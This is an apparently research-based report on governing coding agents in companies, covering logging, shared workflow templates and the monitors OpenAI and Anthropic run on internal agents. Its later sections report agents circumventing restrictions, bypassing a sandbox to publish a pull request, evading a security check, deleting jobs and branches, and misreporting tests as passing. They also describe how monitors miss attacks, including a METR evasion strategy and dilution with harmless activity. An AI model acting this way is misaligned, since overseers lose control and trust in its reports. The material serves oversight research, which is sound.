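Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. If software logged each edit when the agent requested it, about one in 90 logged edits would never have happened. The log therefore has to pair each request with its result.

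The agent's own account of its progress is also weak evidence. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the mark. After correcting for errors in their classifier, Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). These figures exclude checks that Khan made by hand, and they count a failed test as a check because the software records only that a check ran. An organisation that wants to know whether the code worked should also store the test command's result.

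Long sessions create another gap because some viewers load at most 2 MiB of history after a restart. Six of the 45 transcripts exceeded that limit. The paper's abstract puts 48.1% of all transcript data beyond it, but the results section gives 48.1% as those six transcripts' share of the data. If the results section is right, the loss would be a little under a third of the data, because a viewer would still load 2 MiB of each long transcript.

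Faults can also pass from one run to another. The paper reports 24 pairs of sessions where one session read a file the other had written, with a median delay of 8.8 days between writing and reading. A rule that linked sessions only if one started within ten minutes of the other's end identified six of the 24. To trace a fault back through several runs, an investigator needs to know which files each run read and wrote, because timing is a poor guide to which runs are connected.

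### Keeping the agent away from its own record

An agent normally works with the developer's own permissions, so unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents it, the agent can edit or delete the transcript that Claude Code keeps on the developer's machine. It might do this without bad intent, for example by deleting old logs when asked to free up disk space.

If an agent can alter the record of its actions, the organisation cannot rely on that record when it suspects the agent of misconduct. Had Anthropic's subagent been able to rewrite its transcript, even an innocent-looking transcript would not have shown whether it made an honest mistake. Any monitor that reads the traces would have the same problem.

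The most useful protection is to send each log entry quickly to a server where the agent cannot change or delete it. Claude Code exports events every five seconds by default, so each event may be unprotected for a few seconds. The organisation should also lock the telemetry settings, because an agent that can edit the developer's settings file may be able to switch off part of the export for later sessions. When a session uses Anthropic's gateway product, the telemetry takes the user's identity from the organisation's login system and ignores any identity the user set by hand, which makes it harder to put someone else's name on a run.

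A hash chain can reveal later changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. In the prototype that Khan and K S built, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

*hash of this entry = SHA-256(previous hash + contents of this entry)*

If someone changes an old entry in a hash-chained log, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. In a test on a chain of 42,398 entries, the software detected a change to one entry in the middle. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash, so the organisation has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

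### Secrets, privacy and retention

Detailed logs can expose credentials. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 log entries from 16 of the 45 sessions. Many may be false alarms, since the software searched for patterns, but it classed 208 matches to five distinct tokens as high confidence. Of the 1,326 entries, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were tool arguments and only 44 were prompts that a person had typed, so hiding the prompts alone would have removed very little.

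Before storing an entry, the prototype keeps only the approved fields for that type of event. The stored log contained no matches and no commands, prompts or file contents. At the online shop, such a log could show that a run edited code and when, but an investigator would need another source for what the agent wrote and why.

Claude Code's traces can record the first program in a shell command if it is on a fixed list, such as `git` or `npm`, without the arguments, which might contain a password. An organisation that needs full commands can keep the basic fields in one store, open to most engineers, and the content in another, which software has scanned for secrets and only a few investigators can open. If a token still reaches a log, the organisation has to replace the token, because someone may have copied it before the entry was deleted.

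The logs also contain data about developers. Claude Code's events include the developer's email address, and one of its metrics separates time spent on keyboard interaction from time the agent spent working. A manager could use this data to rank employees. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, argues that such figures should describe groups above a minimum size and never individuals, partly because scoring people destroys the trust that honest data depends on. Young is a consultant who tested the method on synthetic data, so the claim about trust is an argument rather than a finding, but it is plausible, especially where developers can switch off the telemetry.

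An incident investigation sometimes needs a developer's name. The collector can replace each email address with a code and leave the key with a small security team, which looks up a name only for a specific incident. The name identifies only the developer who started the session, because Claude Code has no account of its own and attributes every action to that developer, even one that a subagent chose hours later.

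Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, though administrators can change the period. If the double charges had affected only a rare kind of card, the first complaint might have come after the transcript was deleted. Storage costs are a weak reason to delete the basic fields early. The Soei log covers more than five months of one developer's work in 15 MB, and at that rate a thousand developers would produce about 33 GB a year. The full content takes more space and is more dangerous to keep. It makes sense to keep the basic fields for as long as the code is in use, and the content for a few weeks unless investigators need it longer.

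### Usage figures and evidence about risk

Many companies will first encounter agent telemetry as a usage dashboard. AWS's *Coding Agent Insights* describes ready-made dashboards for Codex, Claude Code and Copilot that compare adoption and cost across teams and users. These can show a finance department which team's bill has doubled, but they are poor evidence about risk. The call that deleted PocketOS's database would barely have shown up in a chart of token use, and an engineer who spends heavily may be running a careful migration with tests at every step.

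These figures are limited even as a measure of adoption. Young points out that an employee who tries an assistant twice a week and one whose whole job has changed can both count as active users.

GitLab's beta dashboard is more useful for assessing risk. Besides counting agents, sessions and tool calls, it links each agent to a developer and the projects it touched, and lets a company check whether it has approved the agents in use. For agents on GitLab's own platform, an investigator can open a session to see the prompt, model and tools, and download a copy that nobody can alter. GitLab's announcement gives no evidence that these features have prevented an incident.

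Counts that help assess risk measure what agents were able to do and whether anyone checked it. Examples are the number of runs in bypass mode, the number of commands that reached production without a person's approval, and the share of commits with no test after the last edit. Calculating any of these requires the detailed record.

Usage figures can still show how complete that record is. An agent that an organisation doesn't log, like the one on Anthropic's cluster, still sends requests to a model. If a gateway handled 900 sessions in a week and the collector received events from 850 of them, 50 sessions ran without a full record, and the organisation should find out where they ran.

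## What does a standard workflow fix in place, and does it improve results?

If 300 engineers each build their own agent workflow, it is hard to tell which differences between the workflows matter, even with complete logs. A standard workflow gives many runs the same starting conditions. It combines limits that software enforces with written guidance that the model might not follow. Researchers have mostly tested the guidance. They found small or uneven effects on task success and have rarely measured safety.

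### The parts and what enforces them

| Part | What it fixes in place | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed permissions | Which actions agents may take, and which permission modes engineers may choose | The harness, which refuses the call |
| Sandbox image (a saved copy of a working environment) | The installed software, and the files and networks within reach | The operating system and the network |
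| Approved tool servers | The outside systems that agents can connect to | Software, if the organisation blocks all other servers; a shared list alone is only a default |
| Shared instruction files | Conventions and constraints | Nothing; the model has to comply |
| Shared skills | The method for one kind of task | Nothing; the model decides whether to use the skill and run its scripts |
| Required tests and review | The checks that a change must pass before it merges | The system that hosts the code, which refuses the merge |
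| Owner and version history | Who may change the template, and which version each run used | Access rules on the template's repository; people still have to do the upkeep |

The testing-software company mabl, which has 25 engineers, has described a workflow that combines enforced limits with guidance. Its engineers keep common rules and skills in a central repository, and every other repository has an instruction file for local exceptions. A shared configuration file connects everyone's agents to the same tool servers, including one that reads tickets and one that runs tests. Agents often work in separate copies of a repository, and a hook blocks edits to files in the wrong copy. The rule that agents must confirm a file exists before citing it seems to be only a written instruction, which the model can break.

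At mabl, both instructions and software limit the agent that repairs failed builds. Its instructions are to leave security vulnerabilities and failed test assertions alone. Software stops the repair process if the agent made the last two commits. An AI reviewer can block a merge but can't approve one, and a person must approve every change.

The company also allows only squash merges, which make it harder to trace released code back to a run. Whoever designs the template therefore needs to know what the telemetry relies on.

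According to mabl, the share of failures in which an agent lost track of conventions fell from about 40% to under 5% after it introduced the shared rules. It does not report the total number of failures, so the share may have fallen because other failures became more common.

### How Salesforce and Block share their workflows

Teams at Salesforce tried different approaches, and the organisation then chose which to standardise. One result is the Salesforce Foundation Plugins, a curated library of skills that gives every engineer a common starting point. Teams can add their own skills. Salesforce advises other companies to treat instruction files and skills like code, which presumably means reviewing each change and keeping a history.

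The company wrote that an internal benchmark gave "clear evidence" that the curated skills improve accuracy on Salesforce-specific tasks and reduce unnecessary cost, but it didn't publish the benchmark's numbers. It did publish numbers for two shared settings. Automatically summarising conversations once they reach 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) cut engineering's spending by 24.8% over three weeks, and new default models saved $864,000 in their first week. These figures measure cost rather than code quality, but they show that a large company can see the effect of a shared setting within weeks.

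At Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, about 90% of engineers regularly used AI tools to generate code, but features took just as long to reach customers, according to AI Engineer's *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Angie Jones, who led Block's programme. Agents could write a feature but often ignored the team's conventions, so engineers were reluctant to delegate to them.

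Jones picked about 50 engineers from critical teams, who each committed at least 30% of their time to the programme. In large repositories, they put shared instructions in a file at the root and more specific ones in a file for each service. They also added rules for agents, reusable commands that later became skills, instructions for an AI reviewer, and labels to identify pull requests that involved AI. Anyone who worked in a prepared repository got this guidance without writing it themselves.

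That toolkit was mostly guidance. Agents running in parallel on laptops had been interfering with each other, so Block set a firmer boundary by moving them to isolated cloud workspaces.

Three months into the programme, Jones said AI-authored code was up 69%, reported time savings were up 37%, and automated pull requests had increased 21-fold. AI Engineer points out that the talk gave no baselines or measurement methods, and the figures don't measure delivery time, which was the original problem. Engineers were soon producing three or four times as many pull requests as before, and the changes waited for review.

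### Why telemetry needs shared templates

Suppose 2% of runs fail, and a new line in the instruction file doubles this to 4%. An engineer who then sees two failures in 50 runs can't tell whether the line increased the failure rate, because two or more failures would occur about a quarter of the time at the old rate.

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group to compare two failure rates:

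*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the old failure rate and *p₂* the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 runs each for the old and new instructions.

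An engineer who does 10 runs a day needs about 114 days to collect the runs with the new instructions, and the model and harness may well have changed by then. If 300 engineers use the same template, they need less than half a day.

| Engineers on one template | Runs a day | Days to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | Days to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 114 | 1,380 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 138 |
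| 60 | 600 | 2 | 23 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 5 |

These times assume that the company already has enough runs from before the change and learns immediately which runs failed. They also assume that runs are independent, but one engineer's runs on the same code tend to succeed or fail together. If each engineer contributes 10 runs and the correlation between them is 0.05, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many runs, or about 1,650 per group. 300 engineers can still complete that many in a day.

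The company can pool runs in this way only if the runs share a template. If 300 engineers each write their own workflow and change it on different days, the overall failure rate might double with no sign of which change was responsible. The record also has to show which version of the template each run used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the instruction file's revision among the details to record.

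With a shared template, a company can also run a proper experiment by giving a random half of its engineers the new version and leaving the rest on the old one. A new model or an unusually difficult project is then likely to affect both groups about equally.

### Instruction files and task success

Instruction files have made little difference to average success in controlled studies. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real issues from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had committed instruction files. The agents attempted every task without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own files.

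Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the standard tasks and 2% on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%, with gains for every agent except Claude Code. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost per task by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

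The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. This extra work accounts for the higher cost, but it rarely led them to solve a task they would otherwise have failed.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files made little difference to success rates on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one in its prompt, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. But the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take 120 to 200 tasks.

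Khatri's results do suggest that a file can help by alerting an agent to slow tests. One repository's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt with that file in its prompt and 3.67 times without it. The difference rests on only a handful of tasks and was not statistically significant, but it is plausible, because the agent could not easily have learned that the tests were slow without running them.

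Observational evidence looks more favourable. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares repositories that adopted coding agents and finds that development sped up at every level of configuration, but almost all of the decline in quality occurred in repositories with no committed AI configuration. As the paper notes, teams that write configuration files may simply be more disciplined, so the files may not explain the difference in quality.

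### Curated and self-written skills

Skills have produced larger gains in one major study and almost none in another. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-curated skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. Six of the other seven fields gained more, probably because models already know a lot about programming.

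Li and colleagues also had agents in three of these combinations write their own skills before attempting the tasks, which lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. In an earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in the survey *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points, while curated ones raised it by 16.2. The gain from curated skills was therefore similar in both versions, but self-written skills did more harm in the later one.

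This favours a curated library of skills over letting each agent write its own. It does not show how well an agent's draft would work after an engineer had corrected it. The benchmark may also exaggerate the benefit of skills, because its maintainers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public software engineering skills. They created ten tasks for each skill and ran every task with and without the skill, using four combinations of agent and model. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Four skills significantly improved results, two significantly worsened them, and the other 92 had no significant effect.

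Testing 98 skills at the 5% level would produce about five significant results even if no skill had any effect, so the six found are weaker evidence than the traces. The most helpful skill raised results by 17.7 points because it led agents to use a configuration library that the tasks required. Half of the runs without the skill never added that library. The most harmful skill lowered results by 17.0 points. Traces show agents following a skill's template instead of the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

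A skill seems to help when it supplies a step that the agent would otherwise leave out. Public skills often repeat information a model already has, but a skill about Salesforce's internal systems is more likely to add something new, so the company's unpublished benchmark result is plausible. Longer skills are not better. In SkillsBench, compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and comprehensive ones by only 0.7. Salesforce also found that, past a certain point, extra context made its agents less accurate.

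### Safety and obedience to written rules

Gloaguen and colleagues leave security to future work, and the two skills benchmarks score only whether the result passes its tests. How often agents obey written rules is more relevant to safety, because a prohibition only works if the agent follows it.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories. They could test 2,053 individual instructions, using model-written scripts to check them against agents' commits. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none of them.

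These figures are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and only 71.3% of the 94 scripts a researcher inspected measured what they were supposed to. Some scripts were too strict, and others counted a commit as compliant without any evidence.

Many instructions can't be checked from a commit. The final files don't show whether an agent ran the linter, a tool that looks for common faults in code, so Voria and colleagues had to exclude such rules. A trace that includes commands would show whether the linter ran, so a company with good telemetry can check whether agents follow rules that outside researchers can't test.

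Agents seem to be worst at obeying rules that require them to refuse a task or hand it over. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents in repositories with policies on AI contributions. Some agents disclosed that they were AI or verified their work as the rules required, but without help none refused or handed over a task when the rules required it. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted the rules, disclosure rose to as much as 77%, but still no agent handed over a task.

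*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the most direct test of security. It compared a rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests. In 90 test steps behind the gate, agents attempted something forbidden three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate stopped all five attempts, but there were too few to show whether the rules file helped.

None of these experiments compares a complete standard workflow, including managed permissions and required review, with workflows that developers put together themselves. The argument that the enforced parts improve safety therefore rests on how they work and on incidents like the one at PocketOS, where a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion.

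### Errors that everyone shares

A mistake in a template reaches everyone who uses it. Dhuri's 278-word rules file included a rule to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a card twice. Another rule was to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not mention these keys. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode kept to the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex wrote code that required the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

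In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that all tests passed, but this was true only of the tests it had written, and fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Those 11 steps came from only four repositories, each of which Codex worked through once with the file, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Codex passed every hidden test with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules probably caused the failures. A company that had tried this template only with Claude Code would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to test a template with every agent that will use it.

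Sharing a template makes a fault in it easier to find. If a bad line raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%, detecting it takes 1,140 runs, which will include about 23 extra failures. One engineer might take 114 days to make those runs, while 300 engineers sharing the template could make them in a morning. The template's owner can then repair the fault for all of them with one change. If they had each built their own workflow, they might have many different faults, and someone would have to find each one separately.

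This reply is weaker when failures take time to appear. If the company learns of them only after five working days, 300 engineers will have made 15,000 runs with the bad template and caused about 300 extra failures. Giving the new version to 30 engineers first would cut the extra failures to about 30. The smaller group would reach 1,140 runs in four days, so a staged release doesn't delay the answer by much.

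However, counting failures does not prevent a single disastrous run. If a template's instructions lead agents to start subagents in bypass mode, as the legacy instructions at Anthropic did, a subagent could destroy something important on the first day. The template's owner should check for such settings before releasing it, and an administrator should be able to block them whatever the template contains.

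Shared rules can also make review less likely to catch a mistake. The AI reviewer at mabl loads the same rules as the agents that write the code. If those rules included the online shop's retry rule, the reviewer might accept the change that caused the double charges. Human approval helps more when the person judges what the change does instead of checking it against the same rules.

### Templates that go out of date

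Teams often write an instruction file once and never revisit it. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 23.0% of 356 repositories had AI configuration files that referred to code that no longer exists. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes the related mistakes of leaving a generated file unreviewed and giving the agent contradictory instructions.

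Coding agents can follow outdated instructions even when the existing code is correct. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention, such as printing messages to the screen, and the working code followed another, such as writing them to a log. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature to each project, 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file.

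Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Models learn to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text in a web page or file can't redirect them.

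A short addition to the user's own instruction file largely solved the problem. It told agents to follow the existing code when the documentation contradicted it, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the addition. A company could send these reports to the template's owner, who would then learn about an outdated line from ordinary work.

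The addition could backfire during a migration, when the file describes the new convention and most of the code still follows the old one. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was the outdated source. An owner therefore needs to state which conventions the company is changing, so that agents don't keep copying the old code.

Software can also check for outdated guidance. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its developers built a detector that runs at the start of a session and warns the agent if source files have changed without a matching update to their documentation. It does not detect incorrect updates.

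### Teams that need different workflows

The engineers who prepared Block's repositories found that patterns from web development did not always suit mobile apps, and that Android and iOS sometimes needed different approaches. They shared common components and let each repository keep its own set-up. Tools differ as well. Han and colleagues found that, with the same model, 40 of their 98 skills raised results in one harness and lowered them in another. Many of these effects were probably close to zero, where chance alone can change the sign, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a skill will work equally well everywhere.

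The sample-size calculation allows for several workflow templates. If 300 engineers divide evenly among five templates, a company can detect a rise from 2% to 4% within any group of 60 in about two days. With 30 templates, detection takes about 11 days. A company loses most of the statistical benefit only when nearly every engineer has a different workflow.

GitLab's *Governing and scaling* proposes standardising the delivery layer, the shared systems code passes through to reach production, while letting teams choose their own coding tools. It argues that forcing one tool on everyone tends to stall because teams have different clients, legal requirements and technical constraints. But if each tool brings its own policies and record of agent activity, control of the agents becomes as fragmented as the tools. GitLab also argues that limits enforced by the workflow are more reliable than instructions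 in a prompt, which fits the evidence on how often agents ignore written rules.

The proposal suits GitLab's business, but it is still a sensible division for tests, review and release, because those checks can apply equally to code from any agent. However, a delivery layer can't control actions that don't pass through it, such as the deletions at PocketOS and Anthropic. A company that lets teams choose their tools therefore also needs common limits on the systems those tools can reach.

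## What has monitoring of internal coding agents caught?

Permissions and sandboxes only stop dangers that someone foresaw, so OpenAI and Anthropic use monitors to check the traces of their own employees' coding agents. Most of the problems they have described involve agents that went beyond what the user had asked for to finish a task. Neither company has reported an agent working against it for a hidden goal of its own, but neither knows how many bad runs its monitors miss.

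### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It reads the whole coding session, including the user's messages and the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool output, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. The monitoring is offline, with reviews done within 30 minutes of a session's end, though OpenAI wrote that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

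The monitor assigns each suspicious session a category and a severity level. OpenAI reserves the top level for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. Human reviewers see only the sessions the monitor flags, so they do not see most employees' conversations. Members of the safety oversight and security incident teams review the moderate cases.

Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered a top-level alert. Assuming "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs.

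In one case, a system denied an agent access, and the agent tried several workarounds before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its developer prompt, the standing instructions it gives the agent, had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. Finding a flaw in a shared prompt may be the most useful kind of catch for a company with standard workflows, because a reviewer who read only the final code would have found a compliant solution and no reason to change the prompt.

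OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with the problems that employees had reported through internal channels. The monitor had flagged all of them, as well as incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that it catches what an attentive employee would catch, but much weaker evidence that it catches actions that are hard to notice, because employees rarely report them.

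The comparison also depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they had reported 100 and it had flagged them all, the upper limit would be 3%.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

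The absence of top-level alerts is still somewhat reassuring. If one run in a million had involved scheming, 20 million runs would have contained about 20 cases, and a monitor with a 50% chance of catching each one would almost certainly have flagged at least one. This reasoning fails if all the cases share a feature that the monitor can't detect.

### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a pipeline with two monitors at the first stage. One reads only what the agent writes, including its extended thinking, the reasoning it produces before it acts. The other also reads the prompts, concentrates on tool calls that can change something, and rereads everything the first monitor flags. For some kinds of traffic, both monitors read only samples. According to thezvi, they look for severe violations of the user's intent, deception, sabotage, weakened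 security, and attempts to make agents harder to observe.

A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, so that researchers can choose about 50 runs a week to read themselves. When they find something strange, they report it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into an investigation. Anthropic has not tested how well those investigations work.

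The pipeline brought to researchers' attention several of the most dangerous actions Claude Mythos Preview took during internal use, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. Anthropic gives no total for either. Mythos Preview also twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The pipeline's first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it prioritises risks that could lead to catastrophe.

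The monitoring software detected these deletions but then discarded the evidence. They are separate from the deletions by the subagent in bypass mode, which no monitor covered. A company that mainly uses agents to ship software should probably set different priorities from Anthropic's, because it needs to know about mass deletions.

Anthropic tested the monitor that reads prompts on several sets of transcripts. The results below are for the version in use in April.

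| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Attempts at a hidden side task by an agent with extended thinking | 97% |
| A benchmark of hard cases | 87% |
| The same hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 63% |
| The same hard cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Real internal runs chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
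| The best attack strategy devised by a METR staff member | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

Long runs are evidently harder to monitor. The share flagged fell from 87% to 63% when harmless activity came only before the bad action, and coding agents produce a lot of harmless activity. The share also fell when harmless activity came on both sides, but Anthropic says that test is less like its own system, because its monitor reads a long run many times as it progresses.

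A staff member at METR, the evaluation nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the pipeline and found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught. This result matters more than any average in the table. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to use the pipeline's weaknesses unless someone describes them in the prompt, and the models did not name those weaknesses when asked to guess. This is a reasonable argument about current models, but it means the monitor's reliability depends partly on keeping the weaknesses secret.

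Anthropic also argues that its monitors don't have to catch every attempt, because a model that attacked the company once would probably do so again. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks independently at each with the same probability. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/*n*, and is then:

*P(exactly one attack) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹*

For large *n*, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, so there is at least a 63% chance that the model either never attacks or attacks more than once. If a monitor had an independent 90% chance of catching each attack, it would miss two in a row only 1% of the time. But if both attacks used the strategy from METR's test, the monitor would probably miss both. The argument also helps little with accidents, because the first mass deletion already does the damage.

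### Why a second stage is necessary

Both companies monitor far more runs than people could check. Very few of those runs are seriously bad, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Take some invented numbers. A company has 10 million runs, 100 of them bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and a reviewer who opens one of the 10,090 at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a real problem. In general:

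*share of alerts that are real = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]*

Here *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs the monitor detects, and *f* the share of harmless runs it flags. Better detection would barely help the reviewers, because a monitor that caught all 100 bad runs would still leave them with 10,000 false alarms.

A second stage rereads only the flagged runs, so the company can use a slower, more careful check. The table shows what two filters would do if the team can read 50 runs a week.

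| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Bad runs missed | Weeks to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 | 202 |
| Filter that keeps 80% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 72 | 500 | 13% | 28 | 11 |
| Filter that keeps 40% of real alerts and one in 185 false ones | 36 | 54 | 40% | 64 | 2 |

The stricter filter makes the reviewers' work manageable, but the company now misses 64 of its 100 bad runs, most of which the first stage had found.

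Anthropic's published figures suggest that it faces much the same choice. In April, its second stage discarded 95% of the alerts from the monitor that reads prompts. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. With only five transcripts, the true forwarding rate for such attacks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also wrote that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on detection. By August, thezvi reports, the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real alerts.

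Reading a random sample of the discarded alerts would tell the company little. In the example, the milder filter discards about 9,500 alerts, 18 of them real. A sample of 300 would contain none of the 18 more than half the time, and the reviewers might wrongly conclude that the filter was safe. Planting transcripts of known bad runs, as Anthropic did, is a better test, though it needs far more than five transcripts.

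OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. It seems more likely that both companies have settled on a number of cases that a small team can read than that they have the same amount of trouble. If so, a steady weekly count is weak evidence of whether agents are behaving better or worse.

### The model that OpenAI paused

In OpenAI's clearest example of monitoring that changed a decision, the company paused internal use of a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to the model, then observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

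This model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one test, OpenAI asked it to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only to Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results to GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it had bypassed its sandbox and opened a public pull request.

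OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. The harm was small because the model had disclosed only a good idea. But OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure, and it couldn't have done so if the model had disclosed a customer's data instead.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and bypassed a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the check, so a monitor that read the whole run would have had clear evidence of the problem, even though a filter that checked one action at a time might have let every step through.

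OpenAI then built a monitor that follows a session as it runs. The March system waited until a session had ended, which is little use if the session lasts for weeks. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. But the user wants the task finished, and if the monitor interrupts too often, users may come to resume sessions as automatically as they approve permission prompts. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

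Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It didn't publish the number of replays or a detection rate. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may not have contained the action OpenAI wanted to catch. The test also used known failures, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these.

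One of the misses may have been more serious than "low severity" suggests. On a machine where every command hung, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The damage was low because the machine was already stuck and the command timed out before it ran. The monitor might also miss the same command on a working machine.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began to restore access. Besides adding the monitor, the company had trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs and built new evaluations from the incidents. The improvement may be due as much to that training as to the monitor.

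### Stopping an action before it happens

Unlike an offline monitor, a blocking control can prevent a deletion, but it has to decide within moments, and its false alarms interrupt work. Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented example for coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log that led to the feature. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

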